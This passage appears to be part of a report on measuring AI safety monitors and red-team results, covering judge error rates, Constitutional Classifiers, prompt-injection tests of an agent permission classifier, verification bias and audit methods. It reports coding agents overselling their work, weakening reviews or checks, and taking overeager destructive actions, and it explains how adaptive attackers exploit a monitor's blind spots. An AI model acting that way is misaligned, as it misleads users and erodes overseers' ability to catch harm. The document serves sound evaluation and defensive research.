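A simpler monitor can also be the better choice because it costs less to run and can therefore check more runs. The false-success classifier took about a millisecond per run, while a judge took about four seconds. Suppose a company can afford to have a judge read a random 10% of its agents' runs. A judge that catches 95% of the harmful runs it reads would find only 9.5% of all harmful runs. A classifier that reads every run and catches 51% of the harmful ones would find more than five times as many, if reviewers can handle its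 false alerts.

The company can also combine the classifier and the judge. On tau2-bench, a weighted average of their scores raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855, so the judge added a little information even though it was much worse alone. A language model isn't worth its extra cost as a monitor if it can't improve on a cheap baseline at the same false-positive rate, either alone or combined with that baseline.

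## Red-team tests and the classifiers that score them

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of their attacks that produced the behaviour they wanted. Two classifiers can affect this number. The safeguard is part of the system under attack and is meant to block harmful requests, answers or actions. The testers use the other classifier, the judge, to determine from the results which attacks worked.

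The attack success rate rises when a safeguard misses attacks, but the safeguard's false positives don't affect it. The rate also depends on the judge that scores the attacks, which can report failed attacks as successes (false positives) or overlook real successes (misses).

### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 10% of failed ones as successes. Testers make 1,000 attempts, and 50 succeed. The judge flags 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures, so the testers report 140 successes, a rate of 14% when the true rate is 5%.

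To work backwards from the reported rate, let α be the true success rate. Then

reported rate = catch rate × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α)

and solving for α gives

α = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

Here that is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%.

With this judge, testers would report a success rate of about 10% even if every attack failed. Real improvements would also look small. If a developer halved the true rate from 5% to 2.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 14% to 12%.

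The correction depends heavily on the judge's false-positive rate. If that rate were 8% instead of 10%, the corrected success rate would be 7.3%, and at 12% it would be 2.6%. Even if the testers know the judge's error rates exactly, sampling error from 1,000 attempts gives the corrected rate a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 7.7%.

False positives distort results more when testers make many attempts at the same goal and count it as reached if any attempt succeeds. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 0.1% of failed attempts as successes. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts at one goal and all of them fail, there is a 63% chance that the judge marks at least one as a success.

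### How well judges agree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six ways of judging jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. It reports false-positive rates alongside accuracy and F1 because false positives inflate the attack success rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges were unreliable at identifying harmful responses. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 responses that one judge had scored as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed that 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper reports this share as 78%, which doesn't match its counts.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced subset, and their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. For one of these judges, the AUROC on one model's responses ranged from 0.48 to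 0.64 depending on the attack, so changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much.

These results probably make judges look worse than they are in ordinary use. One judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in the test, so the test left out the plain refusals that make up most failed attacks. The labellers also marked a response as harmful if the model tried to comply but got the facts wrong, and a judge that checks for useful information would reasonably classify such a response as harmless. Because people labelled only responses that the first judge had flagged, the study can't measure how many successful attacks that judge missed.

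A judge that misclassifies hard cases can rank attacks in the wrong order. The researchers corrected each reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

Multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision removes false positives but doesn't add back the misses. In the invented example, precision is 45/140, or 32%, which reduces the reported 14% to 4.5%. Dividing by the 90% catch rate then gives the true rate of 5%.

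Using several judges may not solve the problem. For some kinds of request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Testers therefore need some human labels, including labels for responses that the judge passed.

### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately.

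One published comparison failed the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one, but the new method was tried 392 times on each request and the older one only once. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the gap is little evidence that the new method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to an older Llama model without any jailbreak. With 50 tries per request, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with about 50 tries, but compared it with a single-try baseline of 31%. The studies' judges weren't identical, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage seems to come from the number of tries.

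The second condition can fail even when testers use the same judge, because its error rates may differ between systems. In an example from the paper, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the expected measured success rates are 60% for one and 46% for the other. These figures imply that the judge has a catch rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second.

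This happens with real models too. Researchers testing Claude 2.1 noticed that their judges often mistook its distinctive safe way of responding for harmful compliance, which was rare with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

The requests in a red-team test may not be harmful. A widely cited test classed political activities as prohibited by OpenAI and reported success rates above 80% for such requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered. Even with a judge that detected compliance perfectly, the success rate would have been little use as a measure of safety.

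None of this applies to red-teaming that only looks for weaknesses, where one confirmed success is enough.

### Constitutional Classifiers

A safeguard that blocked every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to report how many harmless requests the safeguard they tested blocks, ideally for the same version they attacked.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check what users ask a model and what it answers, and block content about topics such as chemical weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested two main versions:

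| | Prototype | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main test | Over 3,000 estimated hours of human red-teaming | 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No one got all ten target questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give | Blocked 95%, compared with 14% without the classifiers |
| Effect on ordinary use | Refused about 44% of traffic | Raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points |

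The paper's abstract reports both the 3,000 hours of red-teaming and the 0.38-point increase in refusals, but the two figures describe different systems. The version that withstood the red-teamers would have been unusable. The 0.38 points come from a usable version that they hadn't attacked. Sharma and colleagues say this, though a reader who combined the two results would infer an operating point that neither system had.

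They also tried the improved method on the prototype's broader set of topics. It refused about 1.74% of traffic and let through fewer of the red-teamers' old prompts than the prototype had. But the red-teamers had written those prompts for the prototype and had no chance to adapt them to the new system.

The researchers set the later version's thresholds by the Neyman–Pearson approach, with limits on false positives in several sets of ordinary requests.

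The judge's grading was also a problem in this study. The most successful red-teamers mainly exploited its weaknesses, so many high-scoring answers were less useful to an attacker than their scores indicated. That would make the safeguard look weaker than it was.

### A matched comparison of their successors

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a version of the earlier design with three newer ones. They set the thresholds for the first two systems in the table so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the two-stage cascade, they set the second classifier to flag 0.1% when used alone. The production system's first stage is a probe on the model's activations.

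Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of them answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused | Relative compute overhead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
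| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The production system did better than the last generation on both vulnerabilities and refusals. But it refused more traffic than either of the other two new systems, so its lower vulnerability rate doesn't by itself make it the better classifier. Its clearest advantage is its computing overhead, which is about an eighth of the cascade's.

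The vulnerability rates are also uncertain because they come from so few discoveries. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The protected models differed, and the questions and payments changed between some tests, so the red-teamers' task wasn't equally hard in every test.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* compares the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025 and describes an 87% drop. Compared with the last-generation system in the table, the drop is only about a third. That system is the better baseline because the same paper reports its vulnerability rate.

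Systems with matched false-positive rates on WildChat still differed on other traffic. The first two systems had the same target of 0.1%, but one refused almost twice as much production traffic as the other. In a separate comparison at 0.1%, a probe was nearly as good at stopping jailbreaks as a classifier that used much more compute, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests, so it might annoy a chemist much more than it would the average user. Developers of a safeguard against chemical weapons should match monitors' false-positive rates on harmless chemistry questions as well as on general conversation.

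### None of 720 attempts

In its August 2026 auto mode announcement, Anthropic reported a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the models.

If the 720 attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate for one model would be about 0.4%. But the ten attempts at each scenario were repeats, and a model that resists an attack once will often resist it again. If each scenario counts as one trial, there were only 72 independent trials and the bound is about 4%.

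An earlier test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) shows that repeated attempts at the same case can have similar results. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average attack success rate over five malicious tasks was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, almost every case would have succeeded within 25 attempts. Some cases must have been much harder than others, so repeating them added less information than testing new cases would have.

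We can also learn very little about auto mode's classifier from the 720 attempts. Without auto mode or other added safeguards, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. So few attacks got past the models that the classifier had almost nothing to catch, and a fall from two successes to none could easily be chance.

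OpenAI's model resisted a smaller share of attacks on its own, which left more for its safeguard to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic review switched on. Much of the difference between the two companies' results therefore comes from the models' own resistance. The announcement gives no false-positive rate for either safeguard in this test, so we can't tell from it which one better distinguishes attacks from ordinary work.

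### Attackers who adapt

Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the reported results. Attacks often transfer poorly from one model to another. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analysed a public competition with 464 participants and about 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that worked on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. If the newer Claude models are more robust than Opus 4.7, we would expect low success rates, and attacks designed for the newer models might do better.

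CAISI has measured how large this effect can be. It worked with British colleagues to develop new attacks specifically for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tried them on tasks it hadn't used during development. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

An attacker who learns what a monitor blocks can also worsen its operating curve by abandoning attacks with high scores and keeping those with low ones. Ordinary users have no reason to change their behaviour, so the false-positive rate at each threshold stays about the same while the catch rate falls.

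Suppose a test contains ten equally common kinds of attack, and a monitor catches 99% of nine kinds but only 10% of the tenth. Its measured catch rate is about 90%, but it would catch only 10% of attacks from someone who discovers the tenth kind and uses nothing else. A curve measured on fixed attacks is therefore an upper estimate of how well the monitor would do against an attacker who can adapt to it.

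The catch rate in a red-team test isn't necessarily an upper estimate for agents that misbehave by accident, since they aren't searching for the monitor's weak points. Deliberate attacks may be harder to catch than ordinary mistakes, or they may be more blatant and so easier to catch.

After the announcement, Willison (2026) wrote that he would like more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection result. Later that month, Rehberger published an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that it worked in three or four of five runs, depending on the configuration. The attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it shows that a bound from those scenarios doesn't cover other kinds of attack.

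### Hardening auto mode

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, red-teamed the auto mode classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On a retest, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

That figure combines attacks Anthropic had seen with a held-out set it never had access to. The held-out set matters because a developer can fix the attacks it has seen without making the monitor better at catching new ones. On the held-out attacks, the new classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old miss rate on this set was also 12%, the new one would be about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks.

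A held-out set still consists of fixed attacks, so Apollo would have to study the new classifier and design another round of attacks to find out how the classifier does against an attacker who adapts.

Anthropic reported no false-positive rate before or after the change. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) warns developers about blocking too much but gives no error rates. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better operating curve and how much from a lower threshold for blocking.

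In the equal-spread normal model, a classifier with a 12% miss rate and a 0.4% false-positive rate could reach a 7% miss rate just by lowering its threshold slightly, without getting any better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Its false-positive rate would rise to about 0.94%, so it would block 94 of every 10,000 harmless actions instead of 40.

There is some evidence that the classifier did more than lower its threshold. A lower threshold flags everything that a higher one does, so it shouldn't lose any earlier catches, but the new classifier lost about 2% of them. Random variation in a language model's verdicts could explain some of those losses. The added context could also plausibly have improved discrimination, since the same upload can be harmless in a private repository and a leak in a public one. But the classifier could have both improved its discrimination and lowered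 its threshold.

Anthropic could settle this by running the old and new classifiers on the same harmless actions. The 10,000 tool calls from its earlier test would be enough to distinguish 40 false alerts from 94.

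## Data from monitors in use

A monitor in daily use judges real agents doing real work, which no benchmark or red-team test fully reproduces. Operators can count its alerts from the logs and estimate its precision by checking a random sample of them. If they check 200 of 5,000 alerts and find that 40 are real, the estimated precision is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%. Unlike precision on a benchmark, this estimate reflects the true prevalence and the true mix of harmless cases.

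The false-positive rate is also easy to estimate, because when harmful cases are rare, it is close to the number of false alerts divided by the number of cases examined.

The catch rate is much harder, because it depends on how many harmful cases the monitor let pass, and teams rarely check those.

### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when people check mostly the cases a monitor flagged and calculate its error rates from the checked cases alone. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts, and reviewers check every transcript it flags, plus 50 unflagged ones because users complained about them.

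| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts | 500 | 99,500 |
| Checked by a person | 500 | 50 |
| Found to be harmful | 100 | 10 |

Among the checked transcripts, the monitor caught 100 of 110 harmful ones, or 91%. But nobody has checked the other 99,450, and if they contain 90 more harmful transcripts, the true catch rate is 50%. The checked transcripts make the false-positive rate look much worse than it is. The monitor flagged 400 of the 440 harmless ones, or 91%, but its false-positive rate over all traffic is about 0.4%.

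Medical tests have the same problem, because doctors seldom order a biopsy after a normal scan. The review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the same two errors, with estimated sensitivity too high and estimated specificity too low. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find disease in 50. They biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%.

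The standard correction scales each group up to its full size. The abnormal group should contain about 67 diseased patients (50/75 × 100) and the normal group about 50 (5/40 × 400), so the corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

Scaling up works only if nothing except the scan result affected who had a biopsy. It would fail for the transcripts above, because users had a reason to complain about those 50. Treating them as typical would imply 19,900 missed cases.

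### Random audits

Reviewers can estimate the number of misses directly by checking a random sample of the unflagged cases. Suppose they read 1,000 of the 99,500 unflagged transcripts and find one that is harmful. The best estimate is then about 100 misses in total, for a catch rate of 50%. But because the sample contained only one harmful case, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 15% to 98%.

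Even if reviewers find no harmful transcripts in the sample of 1,000, about 300 could remain among the unflagged ones, and the catch rate could be as low as 25%. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of harmful transcripts, reviewers would have to read about 22,000 unflagged transcripts without finding a harmful one.

Cronin and Vickers show that the corrected figures are unstable when audits find few misses. If the doctors in their example had found two diseased patients with normal scans instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. With one it would have been 87%, and with none, 100%. In their simulation of a screening programme with 5,000 patients, of whom 10% had the definitive test, the corrected AUROC was about as uncertain as in a fully checked study of 100 patients.

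A team can estimate misses more precisely with the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged transcripts scored just below the threshold. Reviewers could read 500 of those and 500 of the remaining 97,500. Each harmful transcript found near the threshold would count as 4 misses in the estimate, and each one found elsewhere would count as 195. The estimate is more precise if most misses are near the threshold, but finding a single blatant miss with a low score would raise it by 195.

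A stronger model could read a much larger sample than people can, but the team would then need to know how much that model misses. They would need to know the same about human auditors. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors who had 90 minutes per record could barely tell sabotaged research from honest work.

### Planted cases in live traffic

Testers can also add harmful transcripts to the live stream and count how many the monitor flags. This gives a catch rate without searching unflagged traffic. If they follow the planted cases through human review, they can measure the whole process as well. For example, if a team plants 200 cases, the monitor flags 170 and reviewers confirm 140, the monitor catches 85% but the whole process catches 70%.

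The result applies to real misbehaviour only if the planted cases are as hard to catch as real ones, and Anthropic's March 2026 report on auto mode gives a reason to doubt that they are. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of a company, but 17% of the 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The real cases covered more kinds of misbehaviour, so the comparison isn't exact, but a team that tested only the synthetic attempts would have underestimated the miss rate on the real cases. Planted cases can also be harder to catch than real ones. Apollo Research designed its synthetic attacks to find where the classifier fails, so Anthropic warns against treating the 7% miss rate on those attacks as the rate on real traffic.

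### Estimates from two monitors

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging the animals they catch, releasing them and counting the tags in a second catch. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes a version for two inspectors that uses the number of defects each inspector found alone and the number both found.

The same method works for monitors. Suppose reviewers confirm 80 catches by one monitor and 60 by another, with 40 cases in both lists. The first monitor caught 40 of the second's 60, so its catch rate is about 67%. The estimated number of harmful cases is

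total ≈ (catches by the first × catches by the second) / catches by both = 80 × 60 / 40 = 120

The two monitors found 100 different cases between them, so about 20 escaped both.

This estimate, known as Lincoln–Petersen, requires the two sources to be independent (*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, 2025). Independence is often doubtful, and a wrong assumption about it biases the result (*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, 2022).

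For AI monitors, the bias would usually make the catch rate look too high, because two monitors tend to catch the same blatant cases. Suppose there are 100 blatant cases and 100 subtle ones, and each monitor catches 80% of the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones. Each monitor catches 90 cases, and about 65 of those are caught by both. The formula then gives a total of about 125 cases instead of 200, so each monitor's catch rate appears to be 72% instead of 45%. OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employees' own reports has this weakness.

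A team can ensure independence by making one of the two sources a random audit. The other source can then be as unrepresentative as any, but because harmful cases are rare, the audit still has to be large enough to find some.

### Auto mode's published error rates

Anthropic's March 2026 report gives two operating points for auto mode on real actions. The first stage alone catches 93.4% of overeager actions and blocks 8.5% of harmless calls, while the full pipeline catches 83% and blocks 0.4%. Under the normal model, the first stage has a d′ of about 2.9, so if its threshold could be raised until it blocked only 0.4% of harmless calls, it would catch about 59% of overeager actions. The pipeline's higher catch rate at the same false-positive rate suggests that the second stage improves discrimination as well as making the classifier block less often. This comparison is rough because the first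 stage gives a yes-or-no answer and the catch rates come from just 52 cases.

The first stage's miss rate of 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The rate may be an average over several runs.

The 95% interval around the pipeline's 17% miss rate, 9% to 30%, accounts only for chance, and the true rate could be higher for two reasons. First, Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. An overeager action that nobody noticed couldn't enter the test, so the set has verification bias of its own. Second, Anthropic used the same set to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read. For example, it left out the agent's own messages and tool outputs partly because including them made results on the set worse. A monitor usually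 does somewhat better on cases that influenced its design than on new ones.

The false-positive rate depends on which of the 10,000 employee tool calls were harmless, and the report doesn't explain how anyone decided that. If Anthropic treated them all as harmless, some of the 40 blocks may have been correct. Suppose ten calls were overeager and the classifier blocked eight of them. It would then have blocked 32 harmless calls, a rate of 0.32% instead of 0.4%. If people instead checked the blocked calls and agreed with the classifier too readily, the true rate could be higher than the reported one.

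The labels matter more for precision, which would be 20% if eight of the 40 blocks were correct and zero if none of the calls was harmful.

It's also unclear whether the 10,000 calls included file reads and edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. If half the calls were of this kind, the classifier's false-positive rate on the calls it judged would be 0.8%. Anthropic argues that a false alert does little harm, because the agent learns why the classifier blocked the action and usually finds another way.

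In most of the pipeline's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" without mentioning a force-push, which overwrites the history of shared code. This suggests that the classifier would do worse on tasks where the user's permission is unclear.

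### A stress test on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on such tasks. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests vary in how clearly they identify the target, how many things they could affect and how serious a mistake would be. An answer key for each request lists what the agent may change and what it must leave alone.

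The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus labelled each action using the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful actions (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. The published counts also give operating points for parts of the test:

| Actions | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
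| --- | --- | --- |
| All 253 | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 27 of 91 (30%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| Low-impact targets | 8 of 67 (12%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| High-impact targets | 19 of 75 (25%) | 16 of 46 (35%) |
| Job cancellations | 15 of 32 (47%) | 6 of 57 (11%) |

Over the whole test, auto mode blocked harmful and harmless actions at the same rate, as random blocking would. With high-impact targets, it blocked more of both, as it would with a lower threshold. The classifier distinguished harmful actions from harmless ones only for job cancellations.

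Of the 115 misses, 51 were direct edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions. The test stored its lists of jobs and files inside the project, so when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it could achieve the same effect by editing a list. Many real projects don't keep live operational data in such files, so this gap may matter less for them.

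### Missing permissions

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the remaining failure. The study used AmPermBench to test newer versions of Claude Code, as well as two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 harmful actions and blocked 19 of 52 harmless ones. For 132 of the 143 harmful actions the three agents proposed, the rule that made the action harmful appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

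In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own. A checker that lets the agent delete a colleague's file is scored as missing a harmful action, although nobody told it about the restriction. A cautious checker should arguably block whenever ownership is in doubt, but it would then block many harmless deletions too.

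Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had each product judge the same recorded actions again:

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, rules added | False-positive rate, original request | False-positive rate, rules added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

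Both error rates fell for every product, so the checkers became better at telling the actions apart, not just more cautious. These results are a best case, because the researchers took the added rules from the answer key, while users would have to think of the rules themselves. If they did, the checker might have fewer harmful actions to catch, since none of the agents proposed one in 384 new runs with the rules included.

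The study also shows that a fall in misses can be misleading. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checking model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model refused every one of the 197 requests for a second-stage judgement, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

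Verdicts also varied from run to run. In three runs on the same 24 harmful actions, the default model missed 13, 10 and 16, or between 42% and 67%. A single run over a few dozen cases therefore gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate.

### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The two miss rates come from different kinds of harmful actions. Anthropic's were overeager enough for someone to object, while many of those in AmPermBench differed from permitted actions only in who owned a file or which ticket it belonged to. The harmless actions also differed, since employees' ordinary tool calls are mostly routine and the benchmark's are hard negatives. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias, meaning that a test's error rates depend on the range of patients who take it. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

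A company's own miss rate would depend on its mix of work. If a share w of the harmful actions resembled those in the benchmark and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the expected catch rate would be

catch rate = (1 − w) × 83% + w × 19%

The figure is about 77% with w at 10% and 51% with w at 50%. The overall false-positive rate is even more sensitive. It would double from 0.4% to about 0.8% if only 2% of harmless actions resembled the benchmark's.

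Neither study measured w. A company could estimate it by checking a random sample of its agents' actions for unclear permissions. It should also be cautious about applying the 0.4% to unfamiliar work. On a set of banking and messaging tasks, Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code's checker blocked about 12% of the permitted actions submitted to it.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement compares auto mode with manual approval in real use. Anthropic took sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant serious damage, such as deleting rows from a production database.

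Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm at that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, however, and not of all sessions. They depend on how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode, as an invented example shows:

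| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 (6.3%) | 96 (2.4%) |

Here auto mode has the lower percentage but more harm. If the pipeline flagged sessions in both modes equally often, auto mode would have less than half as much detected harm per session. The rates would be equal if it flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often, which could happen if those sessions run longer and contain more activity that triggers flags. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

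Even those shares would leave out harm in sessions the pipeline didn't flag. If the pipeline misses more harm in one mode than in the other, the comparison is biased, and only a random audit of unflagged sessions in both modes would reveal the bias.

The users also chose their own mode. People working on production databases may prefer to approve each command, and their sessions have more chances for serious harm whoever approves the commands. Careful people may also prefer manual approval, which would bias the result the other way. The 1,053-tester study avoided this problem because a person and auto mode judged the same commands.

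"Manual approval" sessions can include commands that nobody reviewed, because many users have rules that skip most prompts. Some of the harm in these sessions may have come from such commands. If so, the comparison would still be relevant to how people use Claude Code, but it would be weaker evidence about human judgement.

Anthropic gives neither the number of sessions nor the grading model's error rates. If each group had 100 sessions, a difference of six harmful sessions against two could easily be chance, but the same percentages in groups of several thousand probably would not be.

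A randomised rollout would have given much stronger evidence. Anthropic was about to change the default mode for many users, and it could have made the change a few weeks early for a random half of them. Comparing random samples of all sessions from the two halves would remove the bias from both the pipeline's selection of sessions and the users' own choice of mode.

### Estimating how often agents misbehave

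A monitor can also estimate how common misbehaviour is if it reads every session in a sample, not just those another system flagged. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, did this for the AI research organisation Transluce with about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work.

The study looked for two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports, for example by reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them. Monitor evasion means weakening a review or a check without permission. The study used a language model, Claude Opus 5, to label whether each behaviour was present and whether it was severe. A behaviour counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed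 code into production.

| | SWE-chat, any | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, any | Transluce, severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Transluce's "around 2%" is therefore the rate of severe overselling in SWE-chat. The rate would be nearly twenty times higher with the looser definition.

Transluce checked its judge before publishing these rates. Its researchers started with detailed instructions and worked examples and ran the judge on 100 random sessions. They then read cases it had marked as severe, rewrote the instructions, and compared its verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. After several rounds, they had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue that each severe case was innocent and then decide whether to overturn the verdict. They reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

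Most of this work targeted false positives. If a judge caught 90% of severe sessions and wrongly marked 1% of the others as severe, it would report a rate of 1.9% when the true rate was 1.0%. Transluce doesn't publish the judge's error rates, but the judge found severe monitor evasion in at most one of Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, so its false-positive rate on that traffic can't be much above 0.1%. The rate could be higher on SWE-chat, where more sessions may look suspicious, but false positives are unlikely to account for most of the 1.9%.

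The checks provide much less evidence about misses. The second model reviewed only cases that the judge had marked as severe, so it could remove false alarms but not find cases the judge had missed. A random set of 100 sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each kind, too few to estimate a catch rate. If the judge caught 60% of severe monitor evasion and raised no false alarms, the true rate of severe evasion would be 3.2%.

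There are other reasons to expect an undercount. Transluce found it hard to detect lies by omission, because the judge had to check the whole transcript for something that wasn't there. The judge was also instructed to mark a case as severe only if the transcript contained strong evidence. Many sessions had no review process for an agent to evade, so the rate among sessions that had one would be higher than 1.9%.

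The 1.9% rate is also less representative than one might expect from a sample of 4,990 sessions. One user accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. Without those cases, the rate would be about 1.1%. Resampling whole users instead of sessions would give a confidence interval that better reflects this concentration of cases.

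## Product claims about code reviewers, bug finders and guardrails

Companies decide which results to publish about the code reviewers, bug finders and guardrails they sell or give away, and they publish very different kinds of numbers.

AI code reviewers comment on proposed changes to software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the one OpenAI trained for its coding agent, Codex. *The Verification Stack* (OpenHands, 2026) describes one that OpenHands, a maker of coding agents, uses on its own code.

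Vulnerability finders search code for flaws that an attacker could exploit. OpenAI announced one in *Introducing Aardvark* in October 2025 and released it more widely as Codex Security in March 2026.

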